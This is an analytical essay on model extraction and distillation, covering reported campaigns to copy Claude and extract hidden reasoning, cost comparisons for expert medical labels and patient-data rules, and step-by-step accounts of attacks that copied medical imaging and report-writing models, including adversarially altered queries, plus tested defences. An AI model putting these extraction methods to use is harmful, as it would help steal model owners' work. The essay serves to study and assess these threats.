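Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in February 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said Chinese companies were copying their models in coordinated campaigns. Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a prompt and its answer, to three companies. The table combines those figures with the ones Anthropic published in September.

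| Company | Period | Exchanges | What it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | reported February 2026 | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | reported February 2026 | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | reported February 2026 | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
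| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | over 400,000 | Answers to its own users' conversations and coding sessions |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot AI | May–July 2026 | over 23 million | Reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June–July 2026 | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, grading, cybersecurity |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | over 12.1 million | Reasoning |

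These counts and attributions all come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it names and uses the February findings to argue for restricting chip exports to China. The rows cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Lawfare gives an earlier Anthropic figure for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That figure overlaps with the later count, so the two shouldn't be added together.

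Not every exchange becomes a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Several companies also had Claude grade answers, and their own models could then learn from the grades by trial and error. In its own experiments, Anthropic got large improvements from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

Most of the skills in the table involve long, multi-step tasks, and good prompts for these are harder to produce than ordinary questions. A realistic coding session includes a project's files, error messages and a user's changes of mind. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent Claude real conversations between users and their own models, according to Anthropic, and SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude. They would have had less reason to do this if any plausible prompt had been good enough. Records of real work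 therefore still seem worth collecting, even though prompts for a chat model are generally very easy to get.

Some of these companies also used Claude to write the prompts. Xiaomi had it generate both sides of conversations between a developer and a model, and Zhipu had it write tasks as well as solutions. This contradicts the labelling-oracle argument's premise that the attacker already holds the inputs and did not get them from the victim. A chat model can produce both questions and answers, unlike an image classifier, which can't produce new photographs for an attacker to send.

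### Answers with and without the reasoning

Many chat models write out their reasoning before they answer, and copiers often want this text most. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes another attempt to collect hidden reasoning, which began in July 2026.

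A model's reasoning includes steps towards an answer that the answer itself leaves out. Anthropic measured the value of reasoning by training student models on that of Claude Opus 4.8. 许 reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. O'Shei (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI found a similar advantage for exact reasoning in coding and defensive security.

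The 8.6-point difference measures only what full reasoning adds to a summary. Measuring everything the student learned from Claude would require knowing the student's score before training.

Owners can withhold reasoning much as they can withhold soft labels. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the amount of data copiers collect by around 90% to 99%. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

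O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning because customers pay for it and need to see it to notice when an automated task is going wrong. Hiding the reasoning also leaves the final answers available to attackers, and the owner cannot withhold those without losing the customers. Someone who pays for a working program has to receive it, and an attacker who sends the same prompt can train a model on the program.

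## What labelled and private data costs

Prompts for a chat model cost almost nothing, but a skin-lesion classifier needs photographs of real patients and labels from trained doctors, both of which are expensive. Whether an attacker saves money by copying the classifier depends on the price of collecting an input, the price of a true label, and the price of a query.

### When a copy costs less than the original

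Shafran and colleagues count an attack aimed at accuracy as successful if the copy matches the victim's accuracy and costs less than the victim did. Leaving out the cost of training, they write the cost condition as

$$n\,(pl+cc) > n_a\,(pl_a+cc_a).$$

The left side is what the owner paid for $n$ examples, each costing $cc$ to collect and $pl$ to label. The right side is what the attacker pays for $n_a$ inputs, each costing $cc_a$ to collect and $pl_a$ to label. The attacker gets the labels from the victim, so $pl_a$ is the price of one query.

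They work through the condition for CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 images. Anyone can collect pictures of cats and lorries from the internet, so they set the collection cost to zero. Google's labelling service would charge $2,000 for the whole dataset, and Amazon's would charge $2,400, or 4 cents an image. Shafran and colleagues use the $2,400 (which they attribute to Google at this point, although it is their Amazon figure) to find the query price at which two attacks break even:

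$$\frac{\$2{,}400}{20{,}000{,}000}=\$0.00012,\qquad \frac{\$2{,}400}{3{,}000}=\$0.80.$$

The first attacker uses Truong and colleagues' data-free method, with 20 million generated queries. The second sends only the 3,000 real images it has. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the data-free attack is no longer worth the money once the owner charges even a minimal price, while the attack with real images stays well within budget.

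But neither copy matches the victim's accuracy. The data-free copy was about seven points less accurate, and even a copy made with 10% of the training images, which is more than the second attacker has, was 16 points less accurate. It would be fairer to compare the attacker's bill with the lowest cost of building an equally accurate model. Someone who already has 3,000 images could buy true labels for them from Amazon for $120. Since Shafran and colleagues found that training on true labels produces an equally good copy, this attacker saves money only if a query costs less than 4 cents, rather than less than 80 cents.

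Many services have charged far less than 4 cents per query. At Google's minimum price in 2016, 3,000 queries cost $1.50, so $2,400 would have bought 4.8 million. Correia-Silva and colleagues paid about $0.0001 per image to copy Microsoft's service, and at that price 20 million queries would cost about $2,000. Shafran and colleagues treat a query budget the size of the training set as the largest that can be cost-effective, but that holds only if a query costs as much as a label. A victim can therefore be the cheapest source of labels even for everyday photographs, though the total saving is small enough that a few days of an engineer's time could cancel it out.

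### What an expert's label costs

Labels for everyday photographs are cheap because almost anyone can provide them. *FathomNet*, a paper about a database of ocean images, cites estimates that 90% of tasks on Amazon's crowd-work platform pay less than 10 cents and that workers average $3 to $3.50 an hour. Labelling a large dataset is still expensive. The paper puts the cost of labelling the first release of COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, at about $295,000, half of it for tracing the outlines of objects.

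Medical labelling requires more highly paid people and often takes more of their time. Idoko, Paudel and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, used Canadian wages to estimate the cost of developing a model that detects blocked brain arteries in CT scans. For each of 835 training scans, they allowed four minutes for a technician to gather the data and 22 minutes for a radiologist to label it. Gathering the data would cost 2.68 Canadian dollars (CAD) per scan, and labelling it would cost CAD 16.28, about six times as much. Labelling all 835 scans would take about 306 hours and cost about CAD 13,600.

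These figures are estimates, and the one for labelling is probably too low. Idoko and colleagues assume that a radiologist earns CAD 44.61 an hour, the same as a CT technologist, while an emergency physician earns CAD 130.24. At the physician's rate, each label would cost about CAD 48.

Labelling time varies widely between tasks. *S-Chain* (2025), which presents a dataset of brain images, estimates that three doctors needed 600 hours to label 12,000 images, or three minutes per image. In *Learning rate of students detecting and annotating pediatric wrist fractures*, annotators, many of them students, took about 22 seconds per X-ray. True labels may therefore be affordable for an attacker copying a fracture detector but not for one copying a stroke detector.

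Wrong labels raise the cost of labelled data further. *Generative Active Learning for Label-Efficient Pan-Organ Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) reports how long six radiologists took per correctly labelled image. If a label takes time $t$ and a share $a$ of the labels is correct, each correct label takes $t/a$. A radiologist who needs one minute per image and is right 75% of the time spends 80 seconds per correct label. The three junior radiologists took longer per correct label than the three senior ones, so hiring juniors may save less than their lower wages suggest.

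Hospitals can't always get more labels by spending more money, because doctors also have patients to treat. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* that the main limit in hospitals is the availability of experts. In their project on diabetic eye disease, two ophthalmologists had time to expand the labelled set from 81 images to 481. In a test on 36 pairs of images, software that marked likely lesions in advance helped the doctors find more lesions but did not significantly change the time per image.

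### Labels that hospitals already have

Hospitals can often label scans more cheaply, because a radiologist has usually already written a report on each one for the patient's care, and the hospital only has to turn that report into a label. Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?*, compared radiologists with language models at this task on 2,923 reports of scans for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists took about 40 seconds and cost €0.42 per report. Language models labelled the entire set for €2.60 on average, but filled in every field correctly for only 85.1% of reports, compared with 95.0% for the radiologists.

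Combining simple text rules with a language model raised this to 98.5% and cost about €0.40 for the whole set. The comparison favours the combination, because the researchers treated the same text rules' output as correct wherever the rules had not flagged a problem, but the cost advantage is so large that this hardly matters. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* similarly estimates that labelling 4,200 radiology reports would take a person 63 to 126 hours, or cost about $76 with GPT-5.3.

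This shortcut works only for someone who has the reports. A hospital with both scans and reports can label its own data for almost nothing and has little reason to query a victim for labels. An attacker who has only the scans must either pay a radiologist to read them or use the victim's answers as labels.

### Experts who disagree

One expert's label may not be enough. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) had eight experienced pathologists examine tissue images of 792 suspected melanomas. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. Where there was no majority, the most experienced pathologist decided. The panel finally classed 73 lesions as non-invasive melanomas, but had been unanimous on only 10 of them.

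Chest X-rays also divide experts. In *MarkIt*, three radiologists checked 1,000 X-rays for seven findings. Their answers matched 90% of the time, but most X-rays don't show most findings, so even careless readers would often agree. Fleiss's kappa corrects for this. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The radiologists' kappa was 0.63, which implies that they would have agreed about 73% of the time by chance. The pathologists' kappa was 0.70 overall but only 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma.

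An owner can reduce this noise by paying several experts to label each image, which multiplies the labelling cost. Haggenmüller and colleagues' panel made more than 6,000 diagnoses to label 792 lesions. An attacker who queries a model trained on such labels pays only for the query but gets some of the benefit of the whole panel.

The labels an attacker can buy may be much less accurate. The clinic's own dermatologists, who had seen the patients but not the tissue, disagreed with the panel on a third of the lesions. These lesions were all suspicious enough to biopsy, so the figure would be lower for ordinary moles. But if an owner trained the lesion classifier on biopsy results, the classifier could well be more accurate than a dermatologist whom the attacker pays to diagnose from the same photographs. If the owner instead relied on a single doctor, the model has probably learned some of that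 doctor's mistakes.

### Rare cases

If a condition appears in a share $p$ of images, someone who needs $k$ examples of it has to collect about $k/p$ images. Kurtansky, D’Alessandro and colleagues (2024) collected 401,059 images of individual skin lesions from 1,042 patients at seven specialist centres for *The SLICE-3D dataset*. Only 393 showed cancer, and 157 of those were melanomas. At that rate, finding 100 melanomas would take about 255,000 images, even though the centres gave priority to patients who had already had a biopsy or skin cancer.

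Kurtansky and colleagues took cancer diagnoses from biopsy reports and assumed that a lesion was harmless if a dermatologist had seen it during a full skin examination and had not ordered a biopsy. They therefore did not pay experts to label every picture. This is another cheap source of labels that an outsider lacks.

An attacker with a large unlabelled collection can use the victim model to sort it. At 20 seconds a picture, a doctor would need about 1,400 hours to look through 255,000 lesions for melanomas. The same number of queries at Google's 2016 minimum price would cost about $128. The model would miss some melanomas and flag many harmless moles, but the doctor would have fewer pictures to check. This doesn't help an attacker who has no pictures of melanomas.

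### Permission to use patients' data

SLICE-3D shows how much work patient data requires before anyone can share it. Each of the seven centres obtained ethics committee approval. Six relied on patients' written consent, and the seventh had a waiver because its images were anonymous. The researchers cropped a small square around each lesion from whole-body photographs, replaced patients' details with codes, and checked every picture by hand for anything that could identify someone.

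Three of the centres allowed only non-commercial use. The other four provided 217,477 pictures, including 294 cancers, that companies may use commercially. Private medical data is therefore sometimes available to outsiders, but only when hospitals choose to do the work of providing it.

Three sets of rules explain much of the effort:

- In the US, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts how hospitals, insurers and their contractors share patients' records. Under its Safe Harbor rule, data counts as de-identified once the holder has removed 18 kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates and full-face photographs, and does not know that the rest could identify someone.
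- Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places health data among special categories that organisations may not process unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and scientific research under a law with suitable safeguards.
- The European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, sets up a route to health records for research and for training algorithms. Most of these provisions apply from March 2029. An applicant needs a permit, works on the data inside a secure computing environment, and may take out only results that contain no personal data.

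*Data Stealing Attack on Medical Images* (Li, Ayache and Delingette, 2022) describes hospital data stores that give outside researchers remote access to images but don't let them download any. This restriction would prevent an attacker from using the images for ordinary extraction, which requires sending them to a victim model elsewhere.

Downloadable collections also come with conditions. The MIMIC project describes its chest X-ray collection as 377,110 de-identified images from 64,588 emergency patients at one Boston hospital. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) adds labels that programs derived from the radiologists' reports. Its developers de-identified the data to meet the Safe Harbor rule.

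The *MIMIC-CXR Database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024) is called "publicly available", but PhysioNet, the research site that distributes it, gives access only to approved users who have signed an agreement. In the agreement, *Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement 1.5.0*, users promise not to try to identify anyone and not to share access to the data. Uploading the X-rays to a company's online model would probably break the second promise, so an attacker who obtained them legally could still have no legal way to use them as queries.

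PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, is free to use for research, but BIMCV's *PADCHEST Dataset Research Use Agreement* prohibits selling the data and requires approval for each non-academic research project. A university team studying extraction might meet these terms, while a company that wanted to build a rival product would have to explain its plans to the people who run the collection.

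### A bank's lending records

Labels can be expensive even when no expert is needed to produce them. Suppose a bank trains a model to predict whether applicants will repay a five-year loan. The bank gets its labels by lending money and waiting to see who repays. If 2% of borrowers default, 50,000 past loans contain about 1,000 defaults, and the losses on those loans are part of what the labels cost. A new lender would need years to build a similar record, but an attacker who could query the bank's model would get a prediction for each applicant immediately.

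Real loan applications are harder to get. They contain personal data, so a bank needs a legal basis under the GDPR to share them. Financial records are not in themselves a special category under the GDPR, but they can reveal sensitive facts, such as payments to a clinic or a political party. An attacker could invent applicants instead, since a loan application is a row of figures and categories. In Tasumi and colleagues' experiments, however, copies made from invented records were much worse when the published statistics described the wrong mix of people.

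### The argument that copying saves these costs

Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, argue that extraction could let competitors develop medical models at much lower cost. Their argument has four premises:

1. Medical labels are expensive because they often require expert knowledge.
2. The victim model supplies labels, so the attacker doesn't have to pay experts for them.
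3. The attacker needs only unlabelled images, which are easier to gather than labelled ones, even in medicine. Free collections of medical images are available online.
4. A copy trained on the victim's answers to such images is accurate enough to be useful.

The cost estimates support the first premise more strongly for difficult tasks, such as reading stroke scans, than for finding wrist fractures. The second premise holds if queries are cheap and the owner doesn't limit them too strictly. The fourth needs to be tested in experiments on medical models.

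Unlabelled images are easier to gather than labelled ones, but privacy law weakens the third premise because it protects a patient's scan whether or not a diagnosis is attached. The victim can label the scan and save the attacker a radiologist's fee, but the attacker still needs consent, ethics approval and permission to upload it. Public collections avoid some of these requirements, but many already include labels, so the attacker has little need for the victim's.

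### The argument that the attacker pays a similar amount

Shafran and colleagues conclude that people often exaggerate the threat from extraction because the attacker bears costs comparable to the owner's. This conclusion rests on the labelling-oracle argument, in which the attacker has to find suitable inputs and gets only labels from the victim, together with two premises about prices:

1. The attacker pays about as much to collect each suitable input as the owner did, so $cc_a$ is close to $cc$.
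2. Other suppliers sell labels at prices that compete with the victim's.

Shafran and colleagues accept that the premise about label prices fails in medicine, where there may be no cheaper source of labels than the victim. The two sides therefore largely agree that a victim can save an attacker money on medical labels, but they disagree about whether the attacker can get suitable inputs cheaply enough to benefit.

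Idoko and colleagues' estimates show how much room the attacker has. Gathering and labelling a stroke scan costs the hospital CAD 18.96. Suppose the victim charges CAD 1 per query and the attacker needs $r$ times as many scans as the hospital used. The attack then saves money if

$$cc_a < \frac{18.96}{r}-1.$$

| Scans the attacker needs, compared with the hospital | Most the attacker can pay to collect each scan |
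|---|---|
| The same number | CAD 17.96 |
| Three times as many | CAD 5.32 |
| Ten times as many | CAD 0.90 |

The hospital spends CAD 2.68 to gather each scan. An attacker who needs no more scans than the hospital could pay almost seven times that and still save money, which contradicts the claim that equal collection costs make extraction pointless. An attacker who needs ten times as many, perhaps because the scans come from different machines and patients, would have to collect each for a third of the hospital's cost. The number of scans needed depends on how closely the attacker's data resembles the victim's, so whether extraction saves money depends on what data the attacker can get.

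The hospital's CAD 2.68 pays only for a technician to copy a scan from its own archive. It doesn't include the scanner, the years of patients or the permission to use their data, and an outsider may not be able to buy these at any price. Ethics applications and data agreements also cost about the same for a hundred scans as for ten thousand. A fuller condition would add these fixed costs, $F$ for the owner and $F_a$ for the attacker:

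$$F+n\,(pl+cc) > F_a+n_a\,(pl_a+cc_a).$$

For an outsider with no hospital partner, $F_a$ could be much larger than $F$, so extraction could cost more overall even if every label were free.

That calculation applies to an attacker who follows the rules. One who is willing to break the law can skip the ethics application, ignore a data agreement or buy leaked scans, and risks only getting caught. Privacy law therefore raises costs most for universities and established companies, which are the least likely to steal a model. It still hinders thieves somewhat, because hospitals that secure their data to comply with it leak less. A thief who wants to sell a diagnostic model to hospitals may also have trouble with medical regulators, who normally ask what data the developer used to build and test it. Someone who only wants to use the copy privately, or to find inputs that fool the victim, avoids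 that check.

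## Tests on medical models

An attacker without access to a hospital's private scans can still try to copy the model trained on them by sending it scans from elsewhere, or pictures that aren't scans. Experiments on medical models suggest that keeping the scans private makes the copy worse but doesn't prevent copying, and that how much worse depends mostly on whether the attacker can find similar scans.

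### Copying a gallbladder cancer classifier

Raj and colleagues copied two models that classify ultrasound images. The main victim, RadFormer, sorts gallbladder images into normal, benign disease and cancer. Its developers used 1,255 images of 218 patients, and it classifies 90.16% of the test images correctly. The attacker may send 5,000 queries and sees only hard labels. Raj and colleagues took the queries from a public collection of 64 ultrasound videos (15,800 frames) and ignored the labels that came with it.

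After 5,000 queries, the attacker still has about 10,800 unused frames. The method, QueryWise, trains on these as well:

1. The attacker queries the victim with 5,000 frames and trains a first copy on the answers. The attacker keeps 500 of the answers aside for choosing settings.
2. The attacker trains a second copy on both queried and unqueried frames, with the first copy supplying soft labels.

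For a queried frame, the second copy minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{victim}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{first}},$$

where $L_{\text{victim}}$ measures its distance from the victim's hard label and $L_{\text{first}}$ its distance from the first copy's probabilities. For an unqueried frame, which has no label from the victim, it minimises

$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{average}}+\beta\,L_{\text{first}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{average}}$ compares the second copy with a slowly changing average of its own earlier versions, which stops it from reinforcing its latest mistakes. Raj and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.4 and $\beta$ to 0.5. They used an unqueried frame only if the first copy gave one class a probability above 95%.

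The unqueried frames show the copy more ultrasound images, and the first copy's soft labels indicate which classes resemble each other, but the frames carry no new information from the victim. FixMatch, a standard semi-supervised method, reached 65.57%, slightly below the 66.39% from ordinary training on the same kind of queries.

The table shows each copy after the first and second steps. Active learning picked the "varied" frames for being unlike the frames already sent. The last column combines the published sensitivity (the share of cancers recognised) and specificity (the share of other images recognised as not cancer), using the 42 cancers and 80 other images in the test set.

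| Copy's network | Frames sent | Accuracy, three classes | Agreement | Accuracy, cancer or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random | 66.4% → 71.3% | 71.3% → 74.6% | 77% → 80% |
| ResNet-50 | Varied | 71.3% → 73.0% | 68.9% → 80.3% | 82% → 80% |
| Inception-v3 | Random | 69.7% → 70.5% | 71.3% → 72.1% | 75% → 74% |
| ViT | Random | 62.3% → 65.6% | 67.2% → 72.1% | 76% → 74% |
| DeiT | Random | 71.3% → 77.0% | 74.6% → 77.0% | 80% → 81% |
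| Victim | – | 90.2% | – | 91% |

The second step improved three-class accuracy and agreement for every network. It helped two copies and hurt three at classifying images as cancer or not cancer, so much of its benefit came from distinguishing normal gallbladders from those with benign disease.

### The comparison with radiologists

Raj and colleagues stress that their best copy, at 77% accuracy, beat two radiologists who scored 70.0% and 68.3%. That lead is less secure than it looks because the test set is small. *Gallbladder Cancer Ultrasound (GBCU) Dataset* (2022), by Basu, Gupta and colleagues, has 122 test images: 31 normal, 49 benign and 42 malignant. The best copy classified 94 of them correctly, about nine more than the better radiologist.

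If the 122 test images were independent, a score of 77% would have a margin of error of seven or eight points in each direction. The true margin is wider because several images can come from one patient. At the dataset's average of almost six images per patient, the test set would cover only about 21 people. The 77% is also the best of ten results in the table, and four are below the better radiologist's score.

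The comparison between the copies and the radiologists also depends on whether the task is to detect cancer or to sort images into three classes. One radiologist recognised 70.7% of the cancers and 87.3% of the other images, so an overall score of 70.0%, which is lower than both, can only refer to the three-class task. In *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning of Image Representations from Ultrasound Videos*, Basu, Singla and colleagues (2022) report that the same two radiologists scored 81.6% and 78.4% on detecting cancer. The copies scored between 74% and 82% on that task, roughly level with the radiologists.

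The radiologists also worked from the images alone, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they diagnose in a clinic. Still, a copy that roughly matches a specialist on this task could be worth having, even if it scores ten points below the victim.

### Where the video frames came from

Raj and colleagues describe their attacker as having no data from the victim's distribution. But staff at the same hospital in Chandigarh, India, recorded both the videos and the victim's images, using the same model of ultrasound machine. Basu and colleagues confirm that the two collections share no patients. The equivalent for the skin-lesion classifier would be the clinic's photographs of other patients, which are much closer to fresh in-distribution data than to a collection from a hospital abroad.

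The frames do differ from the victim's images. Radiologists chose the victim's still images, while a video also contains moments when the gallbladder is out of view. About 78% of the frames come from videos of patients with cancer, whereas only 21% of the victim's images show cancer. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so 5,000 frames from 64 videos vary far less than 5,000 images of different people.

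These differences may explain why the attacker needed so many queries. The victim's developers trained it on 1,133 images. The attacker sent more than four times as many, and the copy still scored 13 points lower than the victim. That many images are easy to collect from video, since one examination yields hundreds of frames.

The copy's shortfall may also reflect the victim's design. Basu and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50, starting from ImageNet weights, on the private images with their true labels. It scored 78.7% at classifying images as cancer or not, while the ResNet-50 copies scored 77% to 82% across the two steps. The training methods differ, so small gaps mean little, but training this network on the victim's answers to video frames seems to have worked about as well as training it on biopsy-proven labels.

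Someone who could get the videos might not need the victim model. Researchers at the hospital and their partners share both the videos and the labelled images with permanent staff of research institutions who sign a licence agreement. An attacker who obtained the labelled images this way could train on them directly. Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the unlabelled videos and then on the labelled images, and it scored 87.7% at distinguishing cancer from non-cancer, well above any of the copies.

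The experiment therefore shows that keeping particular images private gives little protection when similar images from the same hospital are public. It doesn't show what would happen if the attacker had only ultrasound images from other hospitals, with other machines and patients, which is the situation owners normally hope to create by keeping data private.

### Weaker copies of other medical models

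The second model that Raj and colleagues attacked distinguishes COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia and healthy lungs in ultrasound images with 89.91% accuracy. The attacker drew 5,000 queries from 13,032 images in another public collection.

| Model | Overall accuracy | COVID-19 recognised | Pneumonia recognised | Healthy recognised | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 89.9% | 83.4% | 95.4% | 92.2% | – |
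| Copy, random queries | 66.0% | 40.1% | 74.7% | 80.2% | 70.6% |
| Copy, varied queries | 65.6% | 57.3% | 69.0% | 69.8% | 68.5% |
| Copy, random queries and second step | 63.9% | 33.1% | 72.4% | 81.5% | 71.2% |

These copies were 24 to 26 points behind. The percentages fit a test set of 476 images, 232 of them of healthy lungs, so a model that labeled every image healthy would score 49%. The second step slightly raised agreement with the victim but lowered accuracy. The resulting copy agreed with the victim on seven images out of ten but missed two thirds of the COVID-19 images, so it would be useless for detecting the disease.

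Queries less similar to the victim's data did even worse. Wang and Luan copied a model that classifies microscope images of bowel tissue with 85.72% accuracy. In their table, copies made using everyday photographs as queries were 34.69% accurate, and those made using microscope images of kidney cells were 36.32% accurate. (Their text gives higher figures, 37.06% and 40.15%.) The kidney images helped barely more than the photographs, so an attacker may gain little from medical images that differ in kind from the victim's.

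An attacker with no scans would have to generate them. Raj and colleagues tested a data-free method, Dual Students, on everyday photographs but not on their medical victims. Its copy of a CIFAR-10 model reached 12.86% after 500,000 queries, while QueryWise reached 74.85% with 5,000 real pictures. Ye and colleagues' data-free copy of a skin-cancer model did much better than the Dual Students copy, but random noise did almost as well on their small two-class task.

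The ultrasound collections contradict the claim in *DiMEx* that medical imaging has no suitable public data, though the claim may hold for rarer kinds of scan. Nobody in these studies copied a medical model for which similar images were actually unavailable, so how well keeping the data private protects such a model remains untested.

### Defences on the gallbladder model

Raj and colleagues also tested three defences that alter the victim's answers. Adaptive misinformation gives false answers to unfamiliar queries. The other two, maximum angular deviation and gradient redirection, change answers to push the attacker's training in a wrong direction. The researchers used a simplified RadFormer because the full model doesn't supply the gradients these defences need. The table shows accuracy.

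| Defence | Victim | Copy, random frames | Copy, uncertain frames | Copy, varied frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 70.5% |
| Maximum angular deviation | 80.3% | 78.7% | 64.8% | 72.1% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 88.5% | 62.3% | 65.6% | 73.0% |
| Gradient redirection | 86.9% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 79.5% |

Adaptive misinformation looks like the best defence. It lowered the scores of two of the three copies by 9 and 13 points, and the victim's by less than one. But it didn't lower the third copy's score, and Raj and colleagues conclude that no defence works consistently.

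The figures may be too noisy to rank the defences. Five of the nine copies were more accurate with a defence than without one, one of them by nine points. Corrupted answers shouldn't improve a copy, so much of the variation probably comes from chance in training and from the small test set. Repeated runs would show whether the 13-point reduction is real.

Adaptive misinformation may also do poorly here because frames from the same hospital and the same type of machine may often resemble the victim's training data.

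### Copying a report writer with everyday photographs

Orekondy and colleagues used ImageNet photographs to copy a model that grades diabetic eye disease. Copying a model that writes reports is harder, because the attacker has to get the victim model to use its medical vocabulary.

*Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (Shen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that copied CheXagent, a model with about 8 billion parameters that writes radiology reports on chest X-rays. The attacker sees only the finished report and starts with CIFAR-100 photographs of things such as mushrooms.

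CheXagent writes a chest X-ray report for any image it receives. A photograph of a mushroom contains nothing it has learned to associate with a particular disease, so the model tends to produce the same few simple sentences and rarely mentions an abnormality. Additional near-identical reports provide almost no new information, however long they are, so a copy trained on them learns a radiologist's writing style but very little about disease.

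Shen and colleagues' attack, ADA-STEAL, widens the range of reports in rounds:

1. The attacker queries the victim with photographs and trains the copy on the reports.
2. The attacker asks Zephyr, a public language model, for examples of normal and abnormal descriptions of the airway, lungs, heart, diaphragm and other parts of a chest X-ray. From these the attacker assembles a new target report, choosing abnormal descriptions 80% of the time.
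3. The attacker alters each photograph slightly so that the copy becomes more likely to write the target report.
4. The attacker sends the altered photographs to the victim and trains the copy on whatever the victim writes.

If $x$ is a photograph, $\bar y$ the target report and $L$ the copy's loss on that report, the altered photograph is

$$x' = x-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(S(x),\bar y)\big).$$

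As in Papernot and colleagues' attack, the attacker uses the copy's gradient to move every pixel value by a fixed amount, $\epsilon$, in the direction that makes the target report more likely. (Shen and colleagues print a plus sign, which would make the target report less likely, contrary to their stated aim.) The attack works only if a change that influences the copy also influences the victim, so the copy must already resemble the victim somewhat.

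In one example, the victim model generated a report of an enlarged heart and low lung volumes when given an altered image of a mushroom. This false report is still useful to the attacker, who only needs the victim to associate some visual pattern with those words so that the copy can learn the association.

The attack used 500 photographs and 1,500 queries in total. Shen and colleagues scored the results with RadGraph, a program that extracts findings, body parts and the relations between them from a report and compares them with those in a radiologist's report. Their test sets were MIMIC-CXR and the smaller IU X-ray. One copy started from IDEFICS, a public model trained on pictures and text from many sources, and the other from a version of CheXagent itself.

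| Copy starts from | Test set | Before the attack | Unaltered photographs | ADA-STEAL | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS | MIMIC-CXR | 0.7 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 20.7 |
| IDEFICS | IU X-ray | 0.3 | 14.0 | 19.4 | 26.1 |
| Version of CheXagent | MIMIC-CXR | 0.6 | 16.3 | 18.7 | 20.7 |
| Version of CheXagent | IU X-ray | 0.5 | 22.0 | 25.8 | 26.1 |

With IDEFICS on MIMIC-CXR, ADA-STEAL closed a little over a third of the gap left by unaltered photographs. A simpler variant that altered the photographs without using Zephyr's descriptions also did better than unaltered photographs, but by a smaller margin.

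The victim's reports on unaltered photographs were repetitive and mentioned hardly any disease, yet a copy trained on them scored 12.5, compared with the victim's 20.7. Standard phrases about normal lungs and hearts probably account for much of the copy's score. Scoring one fixed, normal report for every patient would help test this, but Shen and colleagues don't do so. They also leave out CheXbert, which checks the diseases a report mentions, because they consider it unreliable for unusual reports. It is therefore unclear how often the copies would detect an illness.

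In a test on a second victim, Med-Flamingo, ADA-STEAL's copy scored higher than the victim on two general measures of text similarity but lower on RadGraph (1.2, compared with 2.7).

### Mixing in real X-rays

Shen and colleagues expected real X-rays to give the attack's best possible result. They replaced some or all of the starting photographs with X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, part of the victim's training data, and used smaller alterations than in the main test. The copies started from IDEFICS.

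| Starting pictures | MIMIC-CXR | IU X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 14.1 | 22.3 |
| 10% X-rays | 15.5 | 21.1 |
| 50% X-rays | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| X-rays only | 7.9 | 10.4 |

A few X-rays made little difference, but many made the copy much worse. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the alterations, which distort real X-rays. The target reports may add to the damage, because an altered X-ray of a healthy chest can train the copy to report disease in healthy chests. An altered image of a mushroom doesn't pose this problem because it has no correct report.

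An attacker who had real X-rays could send them unaltered and receive varied, relevant reports. Shen and colleagues report no test of this, so the value of real X-rays to such an attacker is still unknown, and the result doesn't mean that photographs are better queries than X-rays.

### Whether the attack uses medical data

Shen and colleagues say that ADA-STEAL works "without any access to medical data". This is true of the images in the main attack, where the attacker collects no X-rays, but the attack uses medical knowledge in other ways.

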